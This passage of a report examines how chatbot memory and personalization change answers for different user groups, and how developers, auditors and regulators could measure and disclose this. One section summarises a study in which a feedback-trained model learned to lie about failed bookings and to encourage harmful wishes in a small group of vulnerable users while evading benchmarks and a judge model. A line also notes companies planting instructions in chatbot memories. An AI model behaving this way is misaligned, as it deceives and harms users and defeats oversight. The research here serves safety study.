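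The method's main weakness is that it uses a substitute for the real product. Companies don't make their chatbots' memory available through APIs, so Jain and colleagues had to build a simple version of their own. Wang and colleagues tested the actual products but collected only one answer per person. A better study would have real users ask the same question several times in their own accounts, with and without memory.

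### Conversations people have already had

Using existing conversations would be cheaper. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines seven datasets of conversations that users consented to share. Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT doctoral graduate, led the project. The platform contains 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. AI companies publish their own reports on how people use chatbots, but Reuel told Guo that no independent source could corroborate them.

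The AI Observatory can help check such reports, but it is poorly suited to comparing answers. It has about five conversations per user and 470 per model. Splitting those 470 by year, topic and the user's gender would leave very few in each category.

Even in a large dataset, answers can differ between groups because the groups asked different questions. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 73,852 people in the United States who shared a year of ChatGPT conversations, and its figures for adults draw on 3.4 million of those conversations. According to one of its reports, mothers ask about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers. If mothers got longer or more cautious medical answers, the most likely explanation would be that they had asked different questions. The project classifies conversations by what the user wrote, publishes only totals, and does not try to compare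 answers.

Stored conversations also usually lack the hidden text about the user. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyses transcripts donated by users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI. They contain what both sides wrote but not how the user or the company had configured the chatbot. Only 145 of the 553 transcripts were usable, because the rest were too short or role-play unconnected with the user's real identity.

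How researchers collect conversations determines what they can learn from them. WildChat, one of the largest public datasets, contains nearly 4.7 million conversations, but it is almost useless for studying memory because about 95 percent of its users appear only once, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). The same paper introduces a dataset of ChatGPT histories that 300 people donated, using their rights under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. *ShareChat* (2025) criticizes datasets collected through a single generic interface, because people normally use particular products, each with its own tools. Its own conversations come from links that users made public, which preserve some of those features. But people choose which conversations to publish, and they are unlikely to choose ones about private matters such as their debts.

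Large collections are more useful for deciding what to ask in an audit. In the Rutgers panel, health was the main subject of one conversation in ten. Among political conversations, 53 percent were about the user's own taxes, benefits, documents or legal situation, and 43 percent were about society. An audit limited to questions about candidates and parties would miss most of what users ask about politics.

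The Rutgers data also suggest that users won't find many problems by themselves. They asked ChatGPT for evidence in 0.22 percent of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36 percent. Some may have checked an answer elsewhere without mentioning it, but in 80 percent of disputes, users mostly asserted a view they already held.

### Making it easier to share

In data donation, users voluntarily give researchers their own chats, memories or answers. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, discusses it alongside transparency reports and direct data sharing by companies. In 2023, researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics made a more detailed case for it in Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming*. They proposed that AI companies voluntarily build a simple way for users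 to send their chats to researchers.

The NYU researchers' argument is partly practical. Without the company's help, researchers have to build a browser extension that copies what is on the screen. This takes time and money, works badly on phones, and may expose them to legal threats. Facebook had threatened legal action over such a tool at NYU. Each extra step also makes the sample less representative, because only the most patient or technically skilled people complete it. The NYU researchers had learned from social media research that more people will give a username than install software or download their viewing history.

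They also argued that donating chats raises fewer privacy problems than donating a social media feed, because a chat contains no posts by other people. This is too optimistic. When participants in the field study shared their ChatGPT memories, Wang and colleagues found information about friends and children who had not agreed to share it. The team therefore published neither the memories nor the raw text of the recommendations.

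Small payments can change who donates. Wang and colleagues invited people with saved memories to share them, and offered a randomly chosen half an extra 40 cents. The offer raised the share who agreed from 21 percent to 44 percent. All participants had to open the memory page whether or not they shared, so effort can't explain much of the reluctance. Most people refused even with payment, and the researchers think the memories they did not get were probably more sensitive. Auditors would most like to test those memories, because a note about an illness or a debt could change an answer more than a note about a favourite film.

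### Who takes part, and what it costs

Everyone in these studies chose to take part, which causes different problems depending on the question. If people who worry about privacy both turn memory off and avoid research panels, a panel will overestimate how much personalization the average user gets. A comparison between men and women may still be accurate, as long as self-selection skews both groups in the same way.

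The Markup wanted a nationally representative panel but struggled to recruit Trump voters, ending up with 674 of them and 1,659 Biden voters. It mentions distrust of polling as one obstacle. Researchers can give the smaller group more weight, but that doesn't help if the Trump voters who joined use Facebook differently from those who stayed away. The NYU researchers likewise point out that no statistical adjustment can fully correct for what makes data donors unusual, because it can't be measured directly.

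Studies that collect answers from real users also lose participants. Half of The Markup's panelists stayed for 42 days or less, and the median panelist provided data on only 18 days. In the study by Jain and colleagues, more than 500 people filled in the first questionnaire. The researchers invited 80 of them, 50 agreed to take part, and 38 finished and passed the attention checks.

Some groups are almost entirely missing from the data. Wang and colleagues recruited only Black and white Americans, most of them fairly young and probably more used to technology than average. Jain and colleagues accepted only people who mainly used English with chatbots, although language is one of the traits most likely to affect the quality of an answer. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat's users are probably more technical than most, because its chatbots were on Hugging Face, a website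 for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* says that public datasets lean towards casual use, which would leave out much of what people do with AI at work.

These gaps are most serious for small groups. The Markup did not compare small groups because it had too few panelists for meaningful results. An auditor who needs 900 members of a group that makes up 2 percent of the population would have to contact 45,000 people at random, even if everyone agreed to take part. Recruiting through community organizations or clinics would be cheaper, but the people found this way might differ from the rest of the group.

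Paying participants is expensive but not prohibitive. Jain and colleagues gave each student a $75 gift card, or $2,850 for the 38 in the analysis. Jain told MIT News that involving people in evaluations is expensive but can reveal new insights (*Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*). Wang and colleagues paid $12 an hour. At that rate, it would cost $21,600 to pay 1,800 people for an hour each, which is enough people to detect the 8-point credit-card gap under the stricter threshold. Monthly rounds would cost about $259,000 a year, before staff and recruitment fees. That is within the range estimated earlier for running AI Watchman's prompts 15 to 25 times a week.

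The Rutgers panel is already large enough for many of these comparisons. If it were representative, it would include almost 1,500 members of a group that makes up 2 percent of the population. But its members have shared the questions they happened to ask. To find group differences, researchers would have to get some of them to ask the same questions from their own accounts, and to repeat this whenever the chatbot changes.

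## What developers can measure from inside

A developer can find out how answers differ between users without recruiting anyone. Its servers already process users' questions, the text the software adds about each user, and the answers.

The developer can therefore rerun a real question with one thing changed. Suppose the assistant's memory of a user mentions diabetes, night shifts and poor English, and the user asks whether to skip breakfast before a blood test. Staff could send the question 20 times with the whole memory and 20 times without the line about English. If 9 answers warn about low blood sugar with the line included and 19 do without it, the line is almost certainly the cause of the difference. An outsider could give an invented user the same three notes, but would first have to guess that this combination matters.

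Only the developer knows which users got which version in an A/B test. Because the assignment is random, a difference in results between the versions comes from the versions, and the developer can check whether that difference is the same for all groups of users. For example, a new memory feature might raise the share of correct answers by 3 percentage points for native speakers of English and lower it by 7 points for everyone else. If nine users in ten are native speakers, the average still rises by 2 points (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 7), and a company that looked only at the average would release the feature.

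Developers often lack reliable information about who their users are. Few people tell a chatbot their race or income, so developers have to ask or guess, and wrong guesses make differences between groups harder to detect.

### OpenAI's test with swapped names

OpenAI has published one internal comparison in detail. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) tested six of the company's models for what they call first-person fairness, meaning fairness towards the chatbot's user. Most earlier research looked at fairness towards people whom institutions judge with software, such as loan applicants.

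The researchers varied the user's name because it was perhaps the most common demographic signal available to chatbots. ChatGPT had access to it in about 15 percent of a user's chats. In one example, the user asks for 5 simple projects for "ece", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When the stored name was Anthony, 95 percent of the answers were about engineering, while the answers for Ashley split about evenly between the two fields. The full version of the paper (2024) adds that changing "5" to "some" made this difference disappear.

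The test worked as follows:

1. The researchers took the first message of a real chat, after removing identifying details. They could not replay the rest, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else.
2. A model answered the message several times, with stored names typical of different groups. The names covered two genders and four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white).
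3. GPT-4o, acting as a "language model research assistant", read two answers to the same message. It judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round.
4. GPT-4o judged each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, so that their order would not affect the result.

The researchers withheld from GPT-4o which answer had gone to which group. When they revealed this, it classified nearly every difference as harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the group labels.

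The score for a prompt *x* is

*h*(*x*) = Pr(stereotype) − Pr(reverse stereotype),

and the overall score is the average of *h*(*x*) over all prompts. The subtraction removes chance. If Ashley and Anthony each had a 50 percent chance of getting engineering projects, a quarter of the pairs would match the stereotype and another quarter would reverse it, so the score would be zero.

To find out where stereotypes occur, researchers used GPT-4o to check about a million real prompts against a list of 66 common tasks in nine domains: art, business and marketing, education, employment, entertainment, health, law, technology and travel. About two thirds of the prompts fitted none of the tasks.

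On random English prompts, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent for the models tested. It was highest for open-ended writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, scored above 2 percent when asked to write a story, while the other five stayed below 1 percent on every task. Scores for racial stereotypes were generally lower than for gender stereotypes, but slightly higher in travel. Eloundou and colleagues also tested four models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found biases roughly 3 to 12 times as large.

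An average this low can still include a few prompts with substantial bias. If GPT-4o called every mismatched pair in the "ece" example a stereotype, that prompt would score about 45 percent. If one prompt in every 450 scored that high and the rest showed no bias, the average would be 0.1 percent. The breakdown by task is therefore more informative than the overall figure.

The researchers also looked for differences in quality, such as accuracy and clarity. They had GPT-4o rate GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 random chats and found no statistically significant difference by gender or race.

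### How far people agreed with the grader

To protect users' privacy, the researchers let only GPT-4o analyse the private chats, and it returned statistics and short descriptions. They checked its judgement on prompts from two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat, which they could show to people recruited through Prolific. The check for gender used 50 pairs of answers.

| Comparison | Correlation between GPT-4o and people | Agreement on the direction of the stereotype |
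|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

The gender results are therefore much more reliable than the racial ones. For Hispanic users, GPT-4o and the human raters disagreed more often than they agreed, so a low score for that group is weak evidence that stereotypes are rare. Graders from other companies did not do much better.

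GPT-4o also listed differences that were not necessarily harmful. It found simpler, less technical language in the answers to users with women's names for 53 percent of prompts, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Human raters agreed only weakly with its ratings of such features. Stories for users with women's names also had female main characters more often. No user could notice such a small difference in language in their own chats, and an outside panel would need thousands of people to detect it.

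### What a name leaves out

Swapping only the name in a message makes the cause of any difference in the answers clear, but it excludes most of what distinguishes real users. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that groups differ in how they write and what they ask about, and that their test cannot detect biases related to these differences. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) adds that the study mainly covered English, common American names and two genders.

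Outside research suggests that this limitation is serious. In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.2 usually failed to infer race from a first name, and Weeber and colleagues found far fewer differences with names than with real chats. The first names OpenAI chose as its signal therefore tend to reveal little. They also give little information about education or proficiency in English, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues found worse answers for users with less of either.

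OpenAI summarized the study by writing that ChatGPT gives "equally high-quality answers" whatever the gender or racial connotations of a name. That does not establish that people with those names get equally good answers. To test this, the company could replay a question with the full memories of different consenting users, then remove lines from those memories one at a time to find the cause of any gap in quality. Outsiders can do part of this because Eloundou and colleagues published the system messages through which OpenAI's models receive a user's profile.

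### The test in later system cards

OpenAI said in 2024 that the method had become part of its standard evaluations. A version of it appears in system cards, the safety documents that the company publishes for new models. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI ran more than 600 short conversations in which the user gives a name ("Hi, I'm Ashley") and then makes a request ("Write a fairytale"). GPT-4o again judged the answers. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The card for GPT-5.6 describes the same test and gives the result in a chart.

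This version is much narrower than the original study. It compares only men's and women's names, and uses a fixed set of prompts on which GPT-4o mini had shown a lot of bias. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the bias in normal use. A fixed set makes it easier to compare models over time. But GPT-5.6 may show bias on prompts where GPT-4o mini did not, and neither the test nor the division by ten would reveal it.

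OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no main section on bias, though OpenAI may still run the test internally. The card does describe two intended differences in how the model treats users. It applies stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18, and it can refuse more requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk.

Both rules may be justified, but they depend on a classification that can be wrong. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager could get a more restricted answer about eating disorders than other adults do. OpenAI can best measure how often this happens and whether it happens more to some groups, such as adults who write in simple English.

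### Behaviour aimed at a few users

Internal comparisons also matter for safety, because a model can learn to treat a small group badly without anyone intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies the effects of training a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This feedback is free and can make a chatbot more pleasant to use, but it rewards whatever users approve of at the time, including flattery and lies they don't notice.

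The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, a second model supplied the ratings, and training made well-rated behaviour more likely. The four kinds of conversation were therapy-like talks about personal problems, travel bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions. In the travel conversations, the booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

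In the first experiments, all users rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value honest advice, so Williams and colleagues then divided the therapy users into two types. Most rated sensible advice highly. The others, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs. The opening text about each user contained hints about their character.

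Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the text did not describe them as gullible, so it could learn from other cues.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the problem. The model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no worse than the original, probably because the prompts did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. An outside auditor using invented users would have the same difficulty unless one of them happened to resemble the vulnerable group. Even a random sample of 100 real users would have a 13 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2 percent of the population.

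Two attempts to prevent the behaviour partly backfired. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce it but improved the benchmark scores, making the model look safer than it was. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

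Developers can also use a language model as a judge to check for such behaviour after training. In these experiments, the judge recognized open encouragement of drug use or violence but often missed subtler manipulation. It also had to read answers to the kinds of conversation used in training, and only the party that trained the model can reliably supply these. Reading the trained model's written reasoning was not a reliable alternative, because the model usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

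The experiment does not show that any commercial chatbot behaves this way. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the ratings were unrealistic. They argue that the result matters if a small share of real people reward harmful answers. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with real people in lower-stakes tasks. Harmful behaviour also emerged when Williams and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters on feedback.

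A developer that trains on feedback should compare answers across kinds of users, even if its average scores are good. It could start with highly rated conversations about drugs, self-harm or money, sort them by what the chatbot knew about the user, and rerun the suspicious ones with that information removed. Because the groups that matter may not match age, race or gender, it should also use software to group users by other patterns, such as how often they ask the chatbot for reassurance.

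### Summaries of what people ask

Developers also study conversations in bulk without changing them. Anthropic does this with a system called Clio ("Claude insights and observations"). *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, describes four main steps. First, a language model writes a short description of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions into clusters and drops those with few chats or users, for example fewer than 50 chats. Next, a model summarizes each remaining cluster. Finally, another model grades each summary's privacy from 1 to 5 so that Anthropic can catch identifying details that slipped through.

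*Clio* (2024) presents this combination as a way to learn from sensitive conversations while protecting the people in them. It can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, but a summary of requests cannot show whether two groups get different answers to the same request. To compare groups, Anthropic would also have to describe the answers, label each chat with the user's group, and account for differences in what the groups ask.

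The rule about small clusters would also hide small groups. If 1,000 people ask about disability benefits and 2 percent of them belong to a particular minority, a cluster for that minority would have only about 20 chats, and a minimum of 50 would remove it. The company could combine several months of chats, or lower the threshold and add noise to the published figures, which would make them less accurate.

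### Should companies have to publish the results?

While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for mandatory reports in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University. They pointed out that nobody outside the companies knew how often chatbots gave wrong medical or legal advice, or how often users met racial, gender or political bias. Social media companies already published figures on harmful content, and researchers could at least see many of the posts. Chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders depend even more on the company.

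Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to define each kind of harmful output, explain how they detect it, report how often it occurred, and describe what they did about it and whether that worked. The company that runs the chatbot would have to report this information, even if someone else built the model. The Center for Democracy & Technology also discusses such reports in *Grounding AI Policy*.

These proposals concern how often harm occurs overall. To reveal group differences, a report would also need the rate for each group, the number of answers behind it and the margin of error. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) comes closer to this by recommending that model providers disclose whom they serve, and that companies that use the models in products disclose how they personalize answers and test them for fairness. This division makes sense because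 a bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model usually knows its customers much better than the model's developer does.

Cost is a reasonable objection, but the amount depends on how much the law requires. Companies can estimate error rates from a sample of chats, and software can pick out the relevant ones. Experts would still have to judge whether medical or legal answers were right. To distinguish an error rate of 2 percent from one of 3 percent, they would need about 3,800 answers per group. If each answer took an expert five minutes at $100 an hour, comparing two groups on one topic would cost about $63,000. Comparing five groups on ten topics would cost about $1.6 million. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford that, but a small start-up often can't, so the duty should depend on the number of users.

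Companies may also object that the reports would reveal trade secrets. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that figures on what people use a chatbot for could help competitors, but they think the market is too concentrated and that consumers would benefit. The objection is weaker for group differences, because a rival learns little from knowing that a chatbot makes more medical errors in Spanish than in English. Details of how the system selects memories are more sensitive, but the company could show them to an auditor in confidence, as it might in an audit required by EU law.

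Selective publication is the harder problem. A company can choose the groups, the questions and the measure, and can stop publishing a test when it likes. OpenAI's record is an example, whatever its reasons were. In 2024 the company reported on two genders and four races, using real chats. By April 2026 its system card covered only gender, using a fixed set of prompts, and in September the card for its most capable model had no main section on bias.

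According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in AI companies' policies, a US bill called the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would make the FTC responsible for disclosure about AI models and let companies comply by publishing system cards. Unless the law also specified which comparisons a card must contain, a company could comply without reporting any differences between users.

A regulator could instead fix the groups, topics and measures before each reporting period and require the company to publish every result, including those that show no difference. Some prompts should come from a fresh random sample of real traffic, because companies can train their models to do well on a known test. An independent auditor should be able to draw that sample and rerun part of it. An auditor without access to the underlying data, like Guidehouse in the Facebook housing case, could not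 tell whether a company had left out conversations that made it look bad.

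## What users can be shown about their own answers

A chatbot could show users some evidence of how personal data affected their own answers. A borrower could not learn from published statistics on group differences whether their mortgage advice depended on a note in the chatbot's memory. The options for showing users this evidence, from weakest to strongest, are a notice that an answer was personalized, a page of stored memories, a display of what the model infers about the user, a second answer written without personal data, and the range of answers that other groups receive.

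### A notice

New York's rule on personalized prices requires businesses to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The law, published by Public.Law as *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, exempts insurers and many financial companies. According to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025), the state's Attorney General asked consumers to report companies that leave the notice out. Shoppers can't do this reliably, because a price without a notice looks the same whether the company used no personal data or ignored the law.

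The National Retail Federation, a trade group, challenged the rule on free-speech grounds, arguing that even a literally true notice can mislead. A federal court rejected the challenge in October 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes the court's reasoning that the duty applies only when a company has set a price in this way, so the notice is "necessarily accurate". The federation appealed, and the New York Attorney General responded in February with the *Brief for Appellee* (2026).

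A chatbot could show a similar notice whenever its software adds text about the user to the prompt. This takes almost no computation, since the software itself adds the text. But if a memory summary goes into every chat, the notice will appear under every answer, including many that the summary did not affect. The notice would then be literally true but misleading, as the retailers feared.

A more useful notice would appear only when the personal data made a difference. In the notation introduced earlier, the developer could calculate

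*L* = *P*(*a* | *m*, *s*, *u*, *w*, *q*) / *P*(*a* | *m*, *s*, ∅, *w*, *q*),

where ∅ means that the text about the user is missing. The model would score the answer it has already written a second time, without that text, which is usually cheaper than writing a new answer. If *L* is close to 1, the answer was about as likely without the personal data. A large *L* does not mean that the difference was important, because opening with the user's first name would also raise it. If the model wrote hidden reasoning before its answer, the calculation would have to include that reasoning too.

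Neither notice shows users what they might have missed. The same words would appear under a vegetarian's list of restaurants and under advice that steers someone towards an expensive lender. No notice would appear when a model gives a worse answer because the question is in poor English, an effect Zhou and colleagues found without any stored data.

In June 2026 New York's legislators went beyond requiring a notice and passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to charge people different prices. The bill, published by the New York State Senate, rewrites the section of the law that contains the notice rule. Groundwork Collaborative's *Groundwork Celebrates Passage of New York’s One Fair Price Act* cites a poll in which 77 percent of likely voters in the state wanted such a ban, though an organization linked to the campaign for the ban helped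 run the poll. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by November 13, according to Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. On November 12, the New York City Council approved its own ban by 44 votes to 5.

The notice may be easier to defend in court than a ban. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) describes a September ruling that temporarily blocked a New York restriction on rent-setting software. The judge treated the software's price recommendations as commercial speech but said the decision was a "close call". Devlin thinks the same reasoning could threaten the One Fair Price Act.

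Notices can also be too broad. On November 20, 2026, New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that their information may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she objected to requiring the warning on all generative AI regardless of context, including artistic work that isn't meant to be factual. Limiting a notice to answers that used stored personal data would avoid part of that objection. Users would also learn something about the particular answer, which they wouldn't from a permanent warning.

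### Asking the chatbot to explain itself

Users could also ask the chatbot what information it had about them and how that affected the answer. Wang and colleagues tested the simplest version by having participants ask whether the chatbot knew their name. Of the 251 people who had put their name in ChatGPT's custom instructions, 97 (39 percent) were told it didn't, and nine got a wrong name. ChatGPT also gave a name to 36 of the 149 people who had not supplied one. The name was correct for 21 of them, so those names had probably reached the model in some other way.

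Newer models may be better at reporting what is in their prompt. Explaining how the prompt affected an answer is harder. To determine whether a note about night shifts changed its medical advice, a chatbot would have to compare that advice with the answer it would have given without the note, and it never generated that answer.

A chatbot's explanation of its answer can be convincing and still wrong. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which models gave plausible but false accounts of how they had reached an answer. A chatbot could give a better explanation if its software let it rerun the question several times without the note, because the user would then be relying on a test instead of the model's account of itself.

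### The memory page

Showing users a page of their stored memories needs no new computation, because the notes already exist. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the study of 2,050 ChatGPT memories mentioned earlier, used data donated by 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States, who had obtained it under the GDPR. ChatGPT had saved memories for 65 of them, an average of about 32 each.

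Dash and colleagues searched the messages behind the memories for words and phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory". They found them for only 84 memories and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96 percent unprompted. The search terms they list are all English, so they may have missed requests in other languages, but they would have had to miss hundreds to change the overall result.

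About 28 percent of the memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, most often names. Only 7 percent contained data in the categories that the law specially protects, mainly health, although Columbia Journalism Review described the full 28 percent as sensitive. OpenAI's policy was not to store specially protected data unless the user asked, yet 54 percent of participants had at least one memory containing it. GPT-4o classified the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74 percent of the time, so these figures are approximate.

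Psychological details were more common, appearing in 52 percent of the memories. One memory recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly in major career decisions. Such a memory might fall outside a legal definition of sensitive data, but it could easily change the career advice the user gets.

Most of the memories were faithful to what people had written. GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77 percent of them directly or in other words, and that another 14 percent followed logically. The remaining 9 percent, or about three memories for the average person, had weak support or none. For example, someone who asked for bands like Nirvana got the memory "User likes Nirvana". Some of the doubtful memories may have been correct, because GPT-4o could not see the files people had uploaded. Dash and colleagues also report that 84 percent of memories were grounded in users' text, but they measured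 this by shared words, and a long chat history contains most common words anyway.

A memory page can mislead because it may list facts that didn't affect a particular answer and omit facts that did. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology found in July 2025 that deleted memories sometimes resurfaced. Microsoft researchers found 31 companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant instructions in chatbots' memories, such as an instruction to treat the company as a trusted source. A user who checked the memory page could spot a planted instruction.

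In the study by Wang and colleagues, 68 percent of the ChatGPT users did not know that the memory page existed. Even among those with memories stored there, 55 percent did not know. After reading their memories, 23 percent wanted to edit them for privacy reasons, but 91 percent still planned to use the memory feature. By the end of the study, after they had seen personalization at work, only 26 percent still planned to use it.

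Wang and colleagues conclude that experience matters far more than information. The drop is large, but the study had no comparison group that answered the same questions without seeing personalized answers. Participants had also switched personalization on at the researchers' request, and some may simply have wanted their old settings back.

### What the model infers about the user

A model can also infer things about its user that never appear on a memory page. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard called TalkTuner that displays some of these inferences beside the chat. They needed access to the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text, so they used Llama 2 13B, a model whose files are public. The system works as follows:

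1. Language models wrote 13,900 conversations with invented users, each with a known age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status.
2. The researchers added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its end. At each layer of the model, these form a list *x* of 5,120 numbers.
3. They trained a linear probe for each category, such as "older adult". The probe multiplies the activations by a list of weights *θ*, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*·*x*)).
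4. To change what the model assumes about the user, the software pushes the activations in a fixed direction *v*, so that *x* becomes *x* + 8*v*. It does this in ten of the model's layers. The directions come from a second set of probes trained for this purpose.

The probes identified the right category in 94 to 98 percent of the invented conversations held back for testing. A probe can detect a pattern that has no effect on the answer, so the researchers also tested whether the model uses the information. They asked 30 questions for each trait and pushed the activations in opposite directions. GPT-4 could tell which answer was meant for which kind of user 93 to 100 percent of the time. Some of the changes were harmful. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed that there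 were no direct flights.

Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They could see the model's guesses change as they typed, and could correct a guess to get a new answer. After six messages, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. Over all the messages, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent).

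The model's guess about a user could help explain an answer even when the guess was wrong. The model took one man for a woman and suggested dresses. The dashboard correctly showed the model's mistaken guess, which is what a user needs to know to understand the answer.

Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day plan after setting socioeconomic status to low. Three people got longer or more detailed answers when they set gender to male. One woman who got better answers this way was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

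Participants wanted to see what the model assumed about them, rating this 6.1 out of 7 on average. But five found it uncomfortable, and seven worried about their privacy. One pointed out that a poor person might not like having to mark themselves as low-status to correct the model.

These results come from a small group in which everyone had a degree and about half had doctorates. Some of the differences in the examples may be due to chance, which someone who changes a setting only once can't rule out. Changing the activations directly may also have a stronger effect than a real user's messages would.

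A dashboard with four traits also leaves a lot out. For example, displaying a model's guesses about race would not have revealed the effect of dialect on OLMo 2, because dialect changed that model's answers without leading it to infer that the user was Black. For ChatGPT or Claude, only the developer could build such a dashboard, because outsiders can't read those models' activations.

Dash and colleagues have since developed Attribution Shield, a tool that warns users before the chatbot stores anything. It predicts what ChatGPT would remember from a message and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it might replace "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a question about strategies for quitting. In their tests, more than 94 percent of the rewritten messages no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. The researchers checked that the messages kept a similar meaning,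 but not whether the answers were still as good. A question about constant hunger and thirst may get a worse answer without the person's age, weight and blood sugar.

### An answer without personal data

The chatbot could also show what it would have written without the user's data, much as EU law requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. The software would send the same question to the model again without the memory text. This roughly doubles the computation, so it makes more sense as a button than as a default. Comparing the two answers is the most direct way to find out what personalization added or removed. A tenant could see, for example, that the answer written without their data mentioned a rent subsidy that their own answer left out.

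A single baseline answer can hide a real difference or suggest a false one. In the earlier blood-test example, the warning appeared in 9 of 20 answers when the prompt included the note about poor English, and in 19 of 20 when it didn't. If those are the true rates, a user who compares one answer of each kind has a 52 percent chance (0.55 × 0.95) of seeing the warning in the baseline answer alone, so almost half of users would miss a serious problem. If a warning appears in half of all answers with or without the note, half of the comparisons will show a difference that the note did not cause. The developer could reduce both errors by generating 20 answers of each kind and reporting how often each important point appears.

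The developer also has to decide which facts about the user the button removes. An answer about voter registration needs the user's state, and a recipe could be dangerous if it doesn't account for the user's peanut allergy. The button should therefore let users choose which facts to remove, and warn them when a fact concerns their safety.

A baseline answer isn't neutral either, because a generic answer fits some users better than others. Wang and colleagues suggest making the defaults less Western so that the majority also gets some answers that don't quite fit. Users might trust a baseline more because it looks impartial, even when their personalized answer is more useful. Removing the memory text also leaves clues about the user in the question's language, spelling or dialect.

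Even so, a baseline has an advantage over general settings, because users don't have to decide in advance when they want personalization. They can choose between two answers to a real question, which is easier. Wang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to write instructions for when to personalize answers. The most common request, from 22 percent, was not to personalize answers about work, while 9 percent wanted personalization only for work. Others wrote instructions too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required".

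### Other people's answers

Several participants in the study by Chen and colleagues changed the settings to see what the chatbot would tell someone else. One said it could be helpful to know "what would other people's answers look like". Showing users these answers addresses epistemic fragmentation more directly than any other option, but it also takes the most computation. With ten groups and 20 answers for each, the developer would have to generate 200 extra answers to one question. This is practical only for common questions that the developer prepares in advance.

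The source of the answers matters as much as their number, because a display that used invented users could spread stereotypes, such as recommending *Black Panther* to every Black user, that mostly don't appear in answers to real users.

Even accurate figures can reinforce stereotypes if the display reduces each group to its most typical answer. In the credit-card example, the headline "Men get premium cards" would be misleading, because 70 percent of the men did not get one. Putting the largest gaps first, as Split Screen did, has a similar effect. People may also take the answer given to their group as the right one for them.

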